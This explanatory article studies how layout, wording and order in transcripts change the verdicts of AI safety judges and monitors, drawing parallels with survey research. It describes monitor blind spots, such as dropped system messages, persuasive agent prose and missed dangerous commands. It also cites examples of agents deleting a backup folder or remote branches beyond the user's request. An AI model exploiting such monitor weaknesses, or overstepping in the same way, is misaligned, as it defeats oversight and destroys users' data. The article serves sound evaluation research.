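# How the formatting and presentation of transcripts change AI safety verdicts

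## What does a model that judges safety actually read?

AI safety work depends on verdicts about whether something an AI system wrote or did was acceptable. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) notes that people would ideally give these verdicts but cannot do so at the scale that testing and live products require. Developers therefore give much of the work to other language models. A model acting as judge reads only a text that software has assembled from a record of the event, and an engineer has decided what that text includes, in what order and under which labels. Survey researchers have long measured how the wording and order of questions change people's answers. Model verdicts should be tested for similar effects, because a safety verdict ought to depend on what happened and not on how the record is presented.

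A judge is a language model that reads a reply or a transcript and rules on it. A transcript is the written record of a conversation, or of the actions of an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own by running commands, browsing or editing files). It is divided into turns, each with a labelled speaker. A monitor is a judge that watches an agent's work for dangerous or forbidden actions. A guard model is trained specifically to classify text as safe or unsafe, and usually runs beside the main model without modifying it (*Agent Safety From Within*, 2026). These terms vary between groups. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) uses "scanner" for any automated search of transcripts, including a plain keyword search, and the AI company Anthropic calls its monitor a classifier.

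### Where the verdicts go

Safety benchmarks are the most visible use of these judges. A benchmark sends a fixed set of requests to a model, and a judge reads the replies. The share of replies the judge labels harmful, called the harmful-response rate, is often the headline figure and is used to rank models. In *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a Chinese-language benchmark, the share of unsafe replies ranged from 11.06% for Qwen3.5-397B-A17B to 28.43% for Kimi-K2.5. One judge can produce many such figures. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) scored six benchmarks with a single prompt a few lines long.

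On a live product, the verdict can decide whether a user ever sees a reply. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes using small, fast classifiers to pick out content on subjects such as biology and self-harm, then a slower reasoning model to check that content against a detailed scheme. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) presents a guard model that scores a reply token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one), so it can flag a reply as unsafe before the reply is finished.

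The third use is reviewing agent activity. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a monitor that checks a coding agent's riskier actions before they run, in place of a person clicking "approve". According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the company made auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from August 14, 2026, and in October announced the same for most of its Claude apps. Judges can also review actions after they run. UK AISI's *Scanners*, the UK AI Security Institute's guide to its testing software, explains how to run judges during a test or over a directory of old logs.

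### From the log to the verdict

In an invented example, a user asks an agent to free up disk space. The agent lists the folders by size and finds that one named "backups" takes up 180 gigabytes. It deletes the folder without asking and reports that it has freed 180 gigabytes. In a similar real incident, which Anthropic adapted from its internal log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a codebase), and the agent tried to delete branches on the remote server when the user may have meant only the local ones.

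The judge's input starts as a log. Dubois and colleagues list what a log can contain: the messages and instructions the model received, its replies, its written reasoning, its tool calls, the output of those tools, and metadata such as timestamps and error codes. Engineers choose what to capture, and no later step can restore what they leave out. For example, a second copy of the backups on another drive would matter a great deal to the verdict, but if neither the agent nor the logging software looked at that drive, the copy won't appear in the log and the judge can't take it into account.

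Software then selects which parts of the transcript reach the judge. Meridian Labs' *LLM Scanner* describes the defaults for the standard judge in Inspect Scout, an open-source tool for analysing transcripts. The defaults keep the reasoning, tool calls and tool output but drop system messages, which hold the operator's standing instructions to the agent. If the operator had written "never delete backups without confirmation" in the system message, that rule would not reach the judge unless someone changed the one setting that excludes system messages.

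Anthropic chose very differently for its coding monitor, which receives the user's messages, the agent's tool calls and little else. The engineers removed the agent's prose because an agent could write persuasive excuses for a bad action. They removed tool output because files and web pages can contain hostile instructions. They accept that if an agent acts on a job number the user never mentioned, the monitor's input won't show whether the agent looked the number up or made it up. In the backup case, this monitor would receive the request and the delete command, but not the folder listing or the closing report. Anthropic has since added some context back, and before certain destructive commands the monitor now also receives the current state of the code repository.

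A model can take in only so much text at once, a limit known as its context window, so transcripts that are too long must also be split or cut. Meridian Labs' *Scanner Tools* explains that Scout splits them into segments that fit within 80% of that window and asks the judge the same question about each. For guard models with a fixed input limit, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RePolicy*, instead kept roughly equal amounts from the beginning and the end and replaced the middle with a marker.

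The remaining content must become text, with speaker labels to show who produced each turn. Scout numbers the messages and writes "user" or "assistant" in front of each. Llama Guard 4, a guard model from Meta, uses "User:" and "Agent:", which Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* shows as ordinary typed text. Jiang and colleagues used several layouts to give the same 7,369 agent records to 19 existing models. General-purpose models received structured data in JSON format. Some guard models received a transcript with role labels. Others accept only a request and a response, so the researchers put all the user's turns in the request and everything else, including the computer's output, in the response. In the backup case, the folder listing would then be part of the agent's "response", although the agent did not write it.

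Such choices can change with a software update. In April 2026, Meridian Labs (2026) released a version of Scout that began to distinguish full, summarised and redacted reasoning when it prepares messages for a judge. Two teams with the same log and question could send the judge different text because only one had updated.

The engineer then adds a question and a policy (the written rules that define what counts as unsafe). Some judges never receive the policy. OpenAI says traditional classifiers infer the rules from thousands of labelled examples, whereas its gpt-oss-safeguard models take a policy and the content together. When a policy is included, its content and position differ between tools. Llama Guard 4's prompt contains the unsafe categories, then the conversation, then a question about only the last message from the chosen speaker. Scout's template also puts the question after the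 transcript. Anthropic's monitor has a fixed template with three slots that customers can edit: the systems they trust, the actions to block and the exceptions.

These choices can determine the verdict in the backup case before any model reads it. Under the *Safety Mid-Training* prompt, the judge decides whether a reply complies with a harmful request. A request to free disk space is not harmful, so the deletion falls outside what the judge checks. None of Llama Guard 4's fourteen default categories, which run from violent crimes to code interpreter abuse, plainly covers the loss of a user's own files. The question in its prompt would also be about the last agent message, which is the harmless report at the end. Anthropic's template treats whatever the agent chose on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, so the deletion is a clear violation. The judges could therefore reach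 different verdicts even if each followed its instructions correctly.

The judge's answer can take several forms. In Scout, the judge writes an explanation and then a last line reading "ANSWER: yes" or "ANSWER: no". Dubois and colleagues recommend putting the explanation before the grade, partly because this makes it easier to check. In *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026), the judge returns a single word, SAFE or HARMFUL. Jiang and colleagues took the probability that the guard model ShieldGemma gave to the word "Yes" and counted 0.5 or more as unsafe. Anthropic's monitor first makes a fast pass that outputs only yes or no and leans towards blocking. Anything this pass flags then goes through a slower one with written reasoning.

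Finally, software extracts the verdict from the model's answer, and this step can also go wrong. Scout searches the answer for its final marker and stores "yes" as true. A February 2026 release fixed a fault in that search, which occurred when a model had already written "Answer:" in the middle of its reasoning. If the transcript was judged in segments, the results must also be combined. A common rule is "any", which labels the whole transcript unsafe if any segment is judged unsafe. *AgentDoG* (2026) used this rule in its evaluation, where the guard model judged each exchange separately. The rule gives a judge more chances to raise a false alarm on a long transcript than on a short one.

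### One deletion, two layouts

Chat models take their input as a list of messages, each with a role: system, user, assistant or tool. An engineer can therefore give a model a record in two ways. One is to replay it as chat turns, with every message in its original role, and add the question at the end. The other is to paste the whole record as quoted text into a single user message. The two layouts compare as follows for the backup case.

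| Piece of the record | Replayed as chat turns | Quoted in one user message |
|---|---|---|
| "Please free up some disk space." | Own message, user slot | Quoted line after the typed word "user" |
| Command that lists folders by size | Own message, assistant slot | Quoted line after "assistant" |
| Listing: "backups, 180 GB" | Own message, tool slot | Quoted line after "tool" |
| Command that deletes "backups" | Own message, assistant slot | Quoted line after "assistant" |
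| "Done. I freed 180 GB." | Own message, assistant slot | Quoted line after "assistant" |
| Policy, and the question "Did the agent take an unsafe action?" | Final message, user slot | Same message, below the quoted record |

The replayed and quoted versions contain the same record, word for word, but place it differently in the judge's input. In the replayed version, the delete command appears where the judge's own earlier output would normally be, while in the quoted version it is part of a document that a user has supplied. Scout's template uses the quoted version, with lines marking where the record begins and ends. The deletion is the same in both versions, so the correct verdict is too. If a judge rules "unsafe" on one and "safe" on the other, the change in verdict is called a flip.

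### Counting a judge's mistakes

Suppose that careful human reviewers read 100 replies and find 20 unsafe and 80 safe. A judge then reads the same replies. It calls 4 of the 20 unsafe ones safe, so its false negative rate, the share of unsafe items it calls safe, is 4/20, or 20%. It calls 8 of the 80 safe ones unsafe, so its false positive rate, the share of safe items it calls unsafe, is 8/80, or 10%. The harmful-response rate counts everything the judge flagged, rightly or wrongly: 16 + 8 = 24 replies, or 24%, against a true figure of 20%. In general, if p is the true unsafe share,

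harmful-response rate = p × (1 − false negative rate) + (1 − p) × false positive rate.

A worse judge can produce the same 24%. If it missed 8 of the unsafe replies and wrongly flagged 12 of the safe ones, its 12 correct flags and 12 wrong ones would still add up to 24. Telling the two judges apart requires a set of trusted labels. For *When Do Model Internals Help?* an author read 624 replies without seeing the judge's labels and marked 258 safe and 366 harmful. Some papers report only overall agreement, which is less informative. The GPT-5-mini judge in *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) matched human labels on 91% of 200 medical queries. That leaves about 18 disagreements, and the percentage does not show how many were harmful replies that the judge let through.

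Published judges differ a good deal on these measures. Eiras and colleagues ran four of them on the same 100 replies, half of them unsafe. WildGuard had a false negative rate of 2% and a false positive rate of 12%. ShieldGemma's rates were 50% and 10%. By the formula, WildGuard would label 55% of the replies harmful and ShieldGemma 30%, when the true share was 50%.

A monitor's false positive interrupts the agent, while a false negative can let it delete the user's backup folder. Anthropic reported a false positive rate of 0.4% on 10,000 real tool calls by its staff, and a false negative rate of 17% on 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted. The second figure comes from a small sample and depends on which cases are included. In a later study that presented 1,053 paid testers with planted, clearly dangerous commands, the monitor missed 11% of the commands and the testers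 missed 86%. The 17% figure is probably more relevant to cases like the backup deletion, because those actions came from agents that were trying to help. In most of the misses that the engineers examined, the monitor had identified the danger correctly but wrongly accepted something the user had said earlier as consent, much as a judge might take "free up some disk space" as permission to delete the backups.

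## When is a changed verdict an error, and how is the error measured?

A changed verdict does not by itself show that presentation caused a mistake. The new presentation may have provided a good reason for a different verdict, or the original verdict may have been such a close call that it would have changed even if the presentation had stayed the same.

### Changes that should matter and changes that should not

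Suppose an engineer adds blank lines between the turns of the backup transcript. The blank lines carry no information about the deletion, so the correct verdict stays the same. This is a content-preserving change, meaning one that alters the presentation but nothing relevant to the correct verdict. If the judge consistently rules "unsafe" without the blank lines and "safe" with them, the layout changed the verdict and one of the two verdicts is wrong, though the comparison does not show which.

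Removing the folder listing, however, takes away the evidence that the agent had seen the name "backups" and the folder's size. Adding a sentence in which the agent says a second copy exists also changes the evidence. A careful human reviewer might change the verdict in either case. The judge could still be making a mistake, for instance by believing an agent that never checked for a second copy, but two different verdicts are not enough to prove it.

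The engineer could also leave the record alone and change the policy, from "never delete files without confirmation" to "avoid deleting important files without good reason". The new rule may then require a different verdict. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) switched five judges from a strict policy to a lenient one, a test in which a judge that never changed its verdict would be failing to follow its instructions. Between 32% and 71% of verdicts changed, and all but one of those changes went from unsafe to safe.

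Software engineers have long tested programs in a similar way. *Test It Before You Trust It* (2025) describes CheckList, a framework that compares a language model's outputs before and after a change to the input. The tester only has to know how the two outputs should be related, not the right answer to either. This is useful for safety transcripts, where trusted labels are expensive. In *MAWILE*, Hassell, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to judges with a tool that makes "invariant" changes, which should leave the verdict unchanged, and "directional" changes, which should shift it in a particular direction.

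A judge needs both kinds of test, because a judge that calls everything safe will never change its verdict. When Hassell and colleagues had the small model Gemma 3 4B mark answers to maths problems, fewer than 4% of its verdicts changed after edits that should not have affected them. But it detected no more than 10% of the edits that should have lowered its verdict. Even a judge that passes both tests may consistently apply the wrong standard.

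Whether a change preserves content also depends on what the judge has to decide. Hassell and colleagues left length changes out of one test because the scoring rules rewarded depth, so a shorter answer might have deserved a lower score. In the backup case, removing the timestamps would be harmless under most policies, but not under one that forbids deletions outside working hours.

### How researchers establish that nothing relevant changed

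The safest method is to leave the original text alone. In *Style Over Substance*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) added fixed passages before or after model replies and used a program to confirm that the original reply was unchanged, byte for byte, in all 2,700 altered samples. The added passages may still have given the judge new information, so the researchers separated those that only change the tone, such as a disclaimer, from those that add a claim, such as a statement that the material is for a university course.

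The researchers count flips from both groups as errors because the harmful content is still there. That is reasonable if the policy covers only whether a reply contains usable harmful detail. If the policy had an exception for authorised training, the added claim would be relevant and the flip would be harder to call an error. Human reviewers confirmed 90 of 100 flips as mistakes by the judge. The other ten came from replies that the source benchmark had labelled as refusals, although a reviewer found usable harmful content in them. One of the two reviewers was an author of the study, and the independent reviewer saw only 40 of the 145 items in the check.

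A rewrite cannot preserve the original text byte for byte. Eiras and colleagues used a model to turn replies into bullet points, news reports and stories, then had people label the new versions without seeing the original labels. The new labels matched the old ones for all the bullet-point and story versions and for 99% of the news versions. This shows that the correct yes-or-no verdict stayed the same, but some details may still have been lost, which would matter if the judge were scoring severity.

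Rewritten policies need a closer check, because a small change in wording can alter the rule. Weng and colleagues accepted a rewrite as equivalent only if three annotators agreed that it preserved six features of the original, including its exceptions and its threshold for harm.

Models can do some of this checking more cheaply. *perturber* (2026), which presents a tool for altering text automatically, used Llama-3.3-70B to compare 313 pairs of original and altered texts. The model rated formatting changes as always keeping the meaning, but word-level changes as doing so only 74% of the time. Researchers who assumed that all word-level changes kept the meaning could count a judge's correct responses to the other 26% as errors. However, the model doing the check may itself be sensitive to wording.

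### Pairs and repeats

The usual experiment uses a paired design, in which the judge sees each item in both formats and the researcher compares the two verdicts. Because the items are the same in both formats, differences in their difficulty cannot be mistaken for an effect of the format. Pairing also reveals changes that cancel out in the overall rates. If ten verdicts move from unsafe to safe and ten others move from safe to unsafe, the harmful-response rate stays the same although the format has changed twenty verdicts.

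Some of those twenty might have changed even without a new format. The noise floor is how often a judge disagrees with itself when given the same input again. Engineers usually try to remove this noise by fixing the model version and setting the "temperature", which controls random variation in the output, to zero. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) tested whether these precautions work by having four judges compare pairs of answers to ordinary questions, ten times each, under fixed settings. On the benchmark Arena-Hard, Claude Haiku 4.5 disagreed with itself in 0.13% of comparisons between runs, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in about 5%.

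All four judges ran on one Google cloud platform, and the study did not isolate the cause of the noise. Earlier work suggests that it may come from servers processing requests in batches, which can change how numbers are rounded. The noise was concentrated in a few close cases. In a pilot with 50 questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same verdict all ten times on 40 of them. On the other ten, two runs disagreed about 32% of the time, so the average across all 50 was 6.4%. Average disagreement can therefore be low even when single verdicts on some items are unreliable.

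Safety judges vary in the same way. Zhou and colleagues ran their judges three times on the original replies and found noise floors from 0.5% for GPT-4o-mini to 4.8% for DeepSeek-Chat. None of the added passages flipped more than 3.5% of DeepSeek-Chat's correct verdicts, so they drew no conclusion about its response to style. A low noise floor does not guarantee robustness. When Gemma 3 4B compared two answers from search agents, Hassell and colleagues found that it changed at most 0.4% of its verdicts on repeat runs, but 14% to 16% after edits that should not have mattered.

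Survey researchers measure noise by asking people the same question twice. *Simple Response Variance* (Biemer, 2004) explains a 1964 model by Hansen, Hurwitz and Pritzker in which each person chooses between two answers by tossing their own weighted coin, with a new toss each time the question is asked. The US Census Bureau's *2010 Census Content Reinterview Survey Evaluation Report* found that, outside Puerto Rico, 1.0% of answers about sex and 6.0% of answers about race differed when interviewers asked again by telephone. Some of those differences may be due to the telephone rather than noise, because many people had first answered on a form.

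The coin model fails if people remember their first answer and repeat it, because their answers then agree too often and the survey underestimates the noise. Caching has the same effect on a judge. If the provider stores an answer and returns it for an identical request, the second run is not a fresh judgement. Ayyagari did not block caching and so treats the measured rates as a lower bound. Adding a harmless random string to each request would have forced a new answer.

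### What the excess flip rate measures

To separate the effect of a change from noise, Weng and colleagues use the excess flip rate, which is the share of verdicts that flip after the change minus the noise floor. This correction can reverse a comparison between judges. They report that GPT-5.4-mini had the highest raw flip rate of any judge when the policy was reworded, at 7% to 9% of items, but its verdicts also flipped on 6.8% of repeats, so its excess was only 1.1%. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a noise floor of 0.7% and a higher excess of 3.6%.

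The coin model shows what this subtraction does. Suppose a judge calls an item unsafe with probability p in the original format and probability q in the new one, and that each run is independent. The verdicts differ if the first is unsafe and the second safe, or the reverse:

flip rate = p(1 − q) + q(1 − p).

Two runs of the original format disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). Subtracting that from the flip rate and simplifying gives

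excess flip rate = (q − p)(1 − 2p).

The first factor, q − p, is the shift the researcher wants to measure. The second depends only on how undecided the judge was in the original format. If the judge always called the item safe in that format, then p = 0 and the excess equals the shift. If the judge was as uncertain as possible, then p = 0.5 and the second factor is zero, so the measure misses any shift, however large.

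A better correction subtracts the average noise of both formats. That average is p(1 − p) + q(1 − q), and taking it from the flip rate leaves

corrected flip rate = (p − q)².

The result is zero only when the two probabilities are equal, and it does not depend on which format counts as the original. The table gives four worked examples.

| p, original format | q, new format | Flip rate | Repeats disagree, original | Repeats disagree, new | Excess flip rate | Corrected flip rate |
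|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 34% | 18% | 42% | 16% | 4% |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 34% | 42% | 18% | −8% | 4% |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 50% | 50% | 18% | 0% | 16% |

In the last row, the new format raises the chance of an "unsafe" verdict from 50% to 90%, but the excess flip rate is zero. The two middle rows compare the same two formats in opposite order, so the difference between the formats is the same size, but the excess is 16% in one row and −8% in the other.

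The correction requires more judgments, because the judge must also see the new format at least twice. The corrected flip rate is the square of the shift, so a value of 4% corresponds to a shift of 20 percentage points (0.2² = 0.04) and doesn't show the direction. If one item shifts up by 0.4 and another down by 0.4, the average corrected flip rate is 16%, while the expected harmful-response rate does not change. A researcher who cares about both individual verdicts and the benchmark's headline figure should report the corrected flip rate and the change in the harmful-response rate. Biemer gives an equation from 1964 in which the expected disagreement between two interviews includes the noise of each interview and the square of the difference between them. For a single item with independent answers, this equation can be rearranged to give the formula for the corrected rate.

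GPT-5.4-mini's excess flip rate was negative on one of its two benchmarks, at −2.9% (95% confidence interval −5.0% to −0.7%). Weng and colleagues attribute this to higher noise on short, formulaic records. High noise alone would cancel out in the subtraction, so something else must contribute. One possibility is that the rewritten policies made the judge more decided, as in the table's third row.

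Another possible cause is how the study counted flips. It took the majority of three runs as the original verdict, and a majority varies less than a single run. If a judge calls an item unsafe 10% of the time in both formats, two single runs disagree 18% of the time, but a single run disagrees with a majority of three only about 12% of the time. Counting flips against the majority and then subtracting the noise between single runs would give an excess flip rate of about −6 percentage points, even though the format had no effect. If the study counted this way, its excess flip rates are somewhat too low, especially for noisy judges.

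### Fourteen verdicts one way and five the other

A difference between two formats may also be due to chance in the sample. The standard test for paired yes-or-no results is the McNemar test, which uses only the items whose verdicts changed. It tests whether those verdicts moved in one direction more often than chance would explain.

Zhou and colleagues report a useful example. They added an opening that reflected on the ethics of the request to 300 harmful replies and gave both versions to GPT-4o-mini. Fourteen verdicts moved from unsafe to safe and five from safe to unsafe. If the opening had no overall direction, each of the 19 changes would be equally likely to go either way, like 19 tosses of a fair coin. There are 524,288 possible sequences of tosses, and 16,664 of them contain five heads or fewer. The probability is therefore 0.032. Doubling it, to allow for an equally lopsided result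 in the other direction, gives p = 0.064. (This p is the test's p-value, not the probability in the formulas above.)

That result is not significant at the usual threshold of 0.05, but the exact test is conservative. In *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) found that the test gave a false alarm 2.0% of the time on average across 9,595 scenarios with no true difference, when the threshold allowed 5%. They recommend the "mid-p" version, which here subtracts the probability of exactly five heads, 0.022, and gives a p-value of about 0.041.

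The mid-p result would cross the threshold if the ethical opening were the only passage tested. But Zhou and colleagues tested nine, which makes a low p-value somewhere much more likely. The Holm correction, which allows for the number of tests, raises the exact result from 0.064 to 0.445 and would raise the mid-p result to about 0.29. Neither is good evidence that the opening pushes the judge's verdicts towards "safe" overall.

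A second comparison on the same replies gives a very different result. Among the replies that GPT-4o-mini first judged correctly, 14 verdicts changed with the new opening and none changed when the judge saw the original again. If the opening caused no more changes than a repeat, the chance of a split as uneven as 14 to 0 would be 2 × (1/2)¹⁴, or about 0.0001. After correction, it is still 0.001.

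The results are compatible because the tests measure different things. The comparison with repeats is strong evidence that the opening changes verdicts more often than a repeat does. It excludes the five verdicts that moved from safe to unsafe, because those replies were harmful and the judge's first verdicts were wrong. The directional test includes them. The net change is nine replies out of 300, or 3 percentage points in the harmful-response rate, which could easily be chance.

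Even the comparison with repeats does not rule out that the opening might have made the judge more erratic without pushing it towards "safe". The judge did become somewhat more erratic, as GPT-4o-mini's three verdicts failed to match on 0.5% of items with the original replies and 3.3% with the ethical opening. (Counting items on which three runs do not all agree gives a figure one and a half times as high as comparing two runs, so noise floors from different studies may not be directly comparable.) To check whether this explained the flips, Zhou and colleagues ran the altered replies three times and took the majority verdict. The flip rate fell only slightly, from 4.8% to 4.5%, and 3.1% of replies flipped in all three runs, so most of the effect was systematic.

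### Unreadable verdicts

These calculations assume that every run produces a verdict. In the second pilot for *Pinned and Still Unstable*, software could not extract a verdict from about 24% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers, while Claude Haiku 4.5 had almost no such failures. Ayyagari traced the problem to a limit of 4,096 tokens per answer. The judge had to write its explanation before its verdict, so answers cut off at the limit had no verdict.

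A normal explanation for this task takes a few hundred tokens. Ayyagari attributes the very long ones to a known fault in which a model repeats the same text until it reaches the limit, and thinks the pilot's unusually small reasoning allowance triggered it. The 24% is therefore not typical of the model. For the main experiment, Ayyagari forced the judges to fill in a fixed structure, with one field for the explanation and another that accepted only "A", "B" or "tie". With this structure, at least 99.8% of verdicts were readable for every judge and benchmark. A fixed structure may also affect how a model reasons, so a researcher should use the same one for both formats.

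Unreadable answers can distort a flip rate considerably. Suppose 100 items go through two formats, 90 have readable verdicts in both, and 5 of those flip. Excluding the other 10 gives a flip rate of 5.6%. Including them gives a rate between 5% and 15%, depending on how many would have flipped. In Weng and colleagues' study, Gemini 3 Flash often returned answers the software could not read. Its excess flip rate was 7.6% without those cases and 26.6% when each counted as a flip. The researchers reported both figures, which is more informative than reporting only one.

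A new format can also change how the judge writes its answer without changing what it decides. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) found that in ordinary benchmarks, models looked much more sensitive to prompt wording when fixed rules were used to read their answers than when another model read them. For a safety judge, the effect depends on how the software handles a missing verdict. If it records "safe", a format that produces more cut-off answers will raise the false negative rate even if the judge had identified every unsafe action.

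## What did survey research learn about wording, order and layout?

Survey researchers have compared versions of a question since at least 1941, when Donald Rugg published a test of two questions about free speech. As CBS News recounts, Rugg asked a random half of a sample whether the United States should "allow" public speeches against democracy, and the other half whether it should "forbid" them. Far more people answered "no" to "allow" than "yes" to "forbid", although the two answers amount to the same thing. *It Depends How You Ask*, a textbook illustration from Macmillan, gives the explanation from Rugg's article that the word "forbid" makes the threat to civil liberties more obvious.

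### Random halves

Researchers call this design a split-ballot experiment. Each respondent gets one version at random, so the two groups should be alike in age, politics and patience, apart from random differences that shrink as the groups grow. If the answers differ by more than chance would produce, researchers can attribute the difference to the wording. A pollster who used "allow" one year and "forbid" the next could not draw that conclusion, because opinion might have changed between the two polls.

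The same design works for the order of questions. In an experiment described by Stark, Silber and colleagues (2018), in *Generalization of Classic Question Order Effects Across Cultures*, the polling company Gallup asked Americans in 2014 whether a married woman who wants no more children should be able to get a legal abortion. Of the people who got this question first, 65.0% said yes. Of those who had just answered a question about abortion when the baby is likely to have a serious defect, 54.8% did. If shares p₁ and p₂ say yes in groups of n₁ and n₂ people, the standard error of the gap, which measures how far chance typically moves it, is

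standard error = √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂].

With 1,963 people split about evenly, this is 2.2 percentage points. The 10.2-point gap is more than four times as large, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

People remember what they have just said, so researchers seldom give one person both versions of a survey. A split ballot instead gives each version to a different group, so unlike a paired test, it shows only the net change in answers and can hide shifts in opposite directions. In *Thoughts on the Nature of Context Effects*, Smith describes an experiment in which questions about feeling alienated from society lowered overall confidence in major companies. Among the least alienated people, confidence was 11.5 points higher after those questions, but there were only 108 people in that group and the rise could easily be chance.

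A gap between the two halves of the sample, like a flipped verdict, does not show which version gave the better answers. Kalton and Schuman (1982), in *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses*, point out that there is usually no outside record to check an opinion against.

### Reporters, unions and the idea of fairness

In 1948, 37% of Americans said that the United States should admit Communist reporters and let them send news home. The figure was 73% among people who were first asked whether a Communist country like Russia should admit American reporters. Herbert Hyman and Paul Sheatsley published this result in 1950, and Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser later repeated the experiment. *Cognitive Processes Underlying Context Effects in Attitude Measurement* (Tourangeau and Rasinski, 1988) reports that support in the later experiment was roughly half without the earlier question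 and nearly three quarters with it. The effect was smaller mainly because more people now supported admitting Communist reporters without the earlier question.

Schuman and Presser attributed the effect to a norm of evenhandedness. People who have just demanded access for American reporters find it hard to refuse Communist reporters the same access, while people who get the Communist question first may simply be giving their opinion of communism. The norm can also lower support. Smith found that among people who would keep Communist reporters out, asking about those reporters first reduced support for American reporters in Russia by about 18 points. The order made little difference among people who would admit Communist reporters. The comparison is rough because question order also changed the size of each group.

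Stark and colleagues tested the evenhandedness explanation with questions about whether labour unions and businesses should be allowed to spend money on elections. If evenhandedness is the cause, order should matter only where people would otherwise treat the two differently. This condition held in seven of eleven samples, which came from ten countries. Order changed the answer to at least one question in all seven, and to neither question in the other four. This supports the explanation more strongly than another repeat of the 1948 result would have, because the explanation also had to predict where order would have no effect.

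### Four steps to an answer

Tourangeau and Rasinski divide answering a survey question into four steps. A person interprets the question, retrieves relevant beliefs and feelings from memory, forms a judgment from them and fits that judgment to the available answers. At each step, an earlier question can shift the answer towards itself, which they call carryover, or away from itself, which they call backfire.

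Their experiment on interpretation asked about the Monetary Control Bill, an obscure bill before Congress. After a block of questions about inflation, 27.5% of people favoured the bill, compared with 12.5% after unrelated questions. People seem to have assumed that the bill was meant to reduce inflation. When the researchers scattered the inflation questions through the questionnaire, support was only 8.8%. A backfire at this step can occur when a general question follows a specific one. In a British experiment reported by Kalton and Schuman, 34% of people said that driving standards in general had fallen, but only 27% said so when they had first been asked about young drivers. Some of them may have thought the general question excluded young drivers.

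At the retrieval step, earlier questions make some beliefs easier to recall. Tourangeau and Rasinski found more support for legal abortion among people who had answered four questions on women's rights than among people who had answered four on traditional values. They expect this effect mainly in people with mixed views, because someone whose beliefs all point the same way will reach the same answer whichever beliefs come to mind. People may also correct for an influence they notice. In one study, moods caused by the weather affected how satisfied people said they were with their lives, unless the interviewer had first asked about the weather.

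An earlier question can give people a principle to apply to a later one, as with the reporters, or a standard of comparison. In another experiment, people who had recalled good events from their past rated their present lives as less happy than did people who had recalled bad ones. The effect reversed when they recalled the events in vivid detail, apparently because the memories then changed their mood.

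The last step is to choose an answer, and people may adjust it to seem consistent or moderate. *Response Alternatives* (Schwarz, 1990) reviews research on what people also learn from the options. For example, someone choosing from a list of daily hours of television may take the middle option to be the normal amount. A list can also draw attention to answers that people would not have thought of. Kalton and Schuman compare two versions of a question about what people most want in a job. When people chose from a list of five options, 59.1% picked important work that gives a feeling of accomplishment. When people answered in their own words, only 21.3% gave a comparable answer, and nearly 60% of answers fitted none of the five options.

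Carryover is most likely when an issue is unfamiliar, or when people have mixed views and the link to the earlier question is not obvious. Backfire is more likely when the earlier item is extreme, when people notice its influence and correct for it, or when a general question seems to exclude a specific one. These conditions can conflict. An obvious block of questions raised support for the Monetary Control Bill, but an equally obvious block about government services lowered support for welfare spending. Tourangeau and Rasinski can explain the difference, because welfare was a familiar issue and the bill was not, but they accept that they cannot always predict which effect will occur.

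### Settling for a good enough answer

The psychologist Jon Krosnick argues that finding the best answer to a survey question takes effort, so people who find the question difficult or have little interest in it may settle for the first acceptable one. He calls this satisficing, a term from the economist Herbert Simon. His theory predicts that the order of the options will matter most for hard questions, tired respondents and people with less practice at such tasks.

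The direction of the order effect depends on whether people read the list or hear it. *Measurement*, a chapter on ageing and self-reports, explains that readers consider written options from the top, which favours early ones (a primacy effect). When an interviewer reads the options aloud, listeners have little time to think about the early ones and tend to start with the last, which favours late ones (a recency effect). Both effects require that the favoured option bring supporting thoughts to mind.

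The 1984 General Social Survey, a long-running US survey, tested whether the order of written options affected answers. Interviewers showed people a card listing 13 qualities and asked which three were most desirable in a child. About two thirds of the sample saw the usual order and the rest saw the reverse. Honesty was third on the usual card, where 65.7% of people chose it, and eleventh on the reversed card, where 48.4% did. Good manners moved from first to last, and the share of people choosing it fell from 26.4% to 10.1%, which took it from fifth to eleventh in popularity.

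The effect was generally larger among people with less education and smaller vocabularies, as satisficing predicts. It almost disappeared when the same people chose the three least important qualities, perhaps because they had become familiar with the list. The assignment was not fully random, and the people who saw the usual order were better educated. But better-educated people tend to value good manners less, so this difference probably made the effect on manners look smaller than it was.

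*Response Order Effects in Dichotomous Categorical Questions Presented Orally* analyses 548 experiments from Gallup telephone surveys, in which people chose between two spoken options. Most of the order effects favoured the second option. They occurred most often when the question or its options were hard to understand and when many other questions came before. The effect can be tiny for simple questions. Kalton and Schuman describe four spoken questions in which the first option, if anything, gained about 2 percentage points.

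People can also save effort by agreeing with a statement whatever it says, a tendency called acquiescence. Schuman and Presser asked some people whether they agreed that individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime, and asked others whether they agreed with the reverse. Kalton and Schuman report that 59.6% agreed with the first statement but only 43.2% disagreed with the second. If everyone either agreed or disagreed, 56.8% must have agreed with the second, so a majority of each group agreed even though the statements were opposites.

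Satisficing explains the effects of question order less well. If those effects came mainly from a lack of effort or skill, they should be stronger in people with less education. Stark and colleagues ran 44 tests of this in the experiment on unions and businesses. Only two were significant, about as many as chance would produce. People who think carefully about an earlier question may be just as likely to let it affect their next answer.

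### How common and how reliable are the effects?

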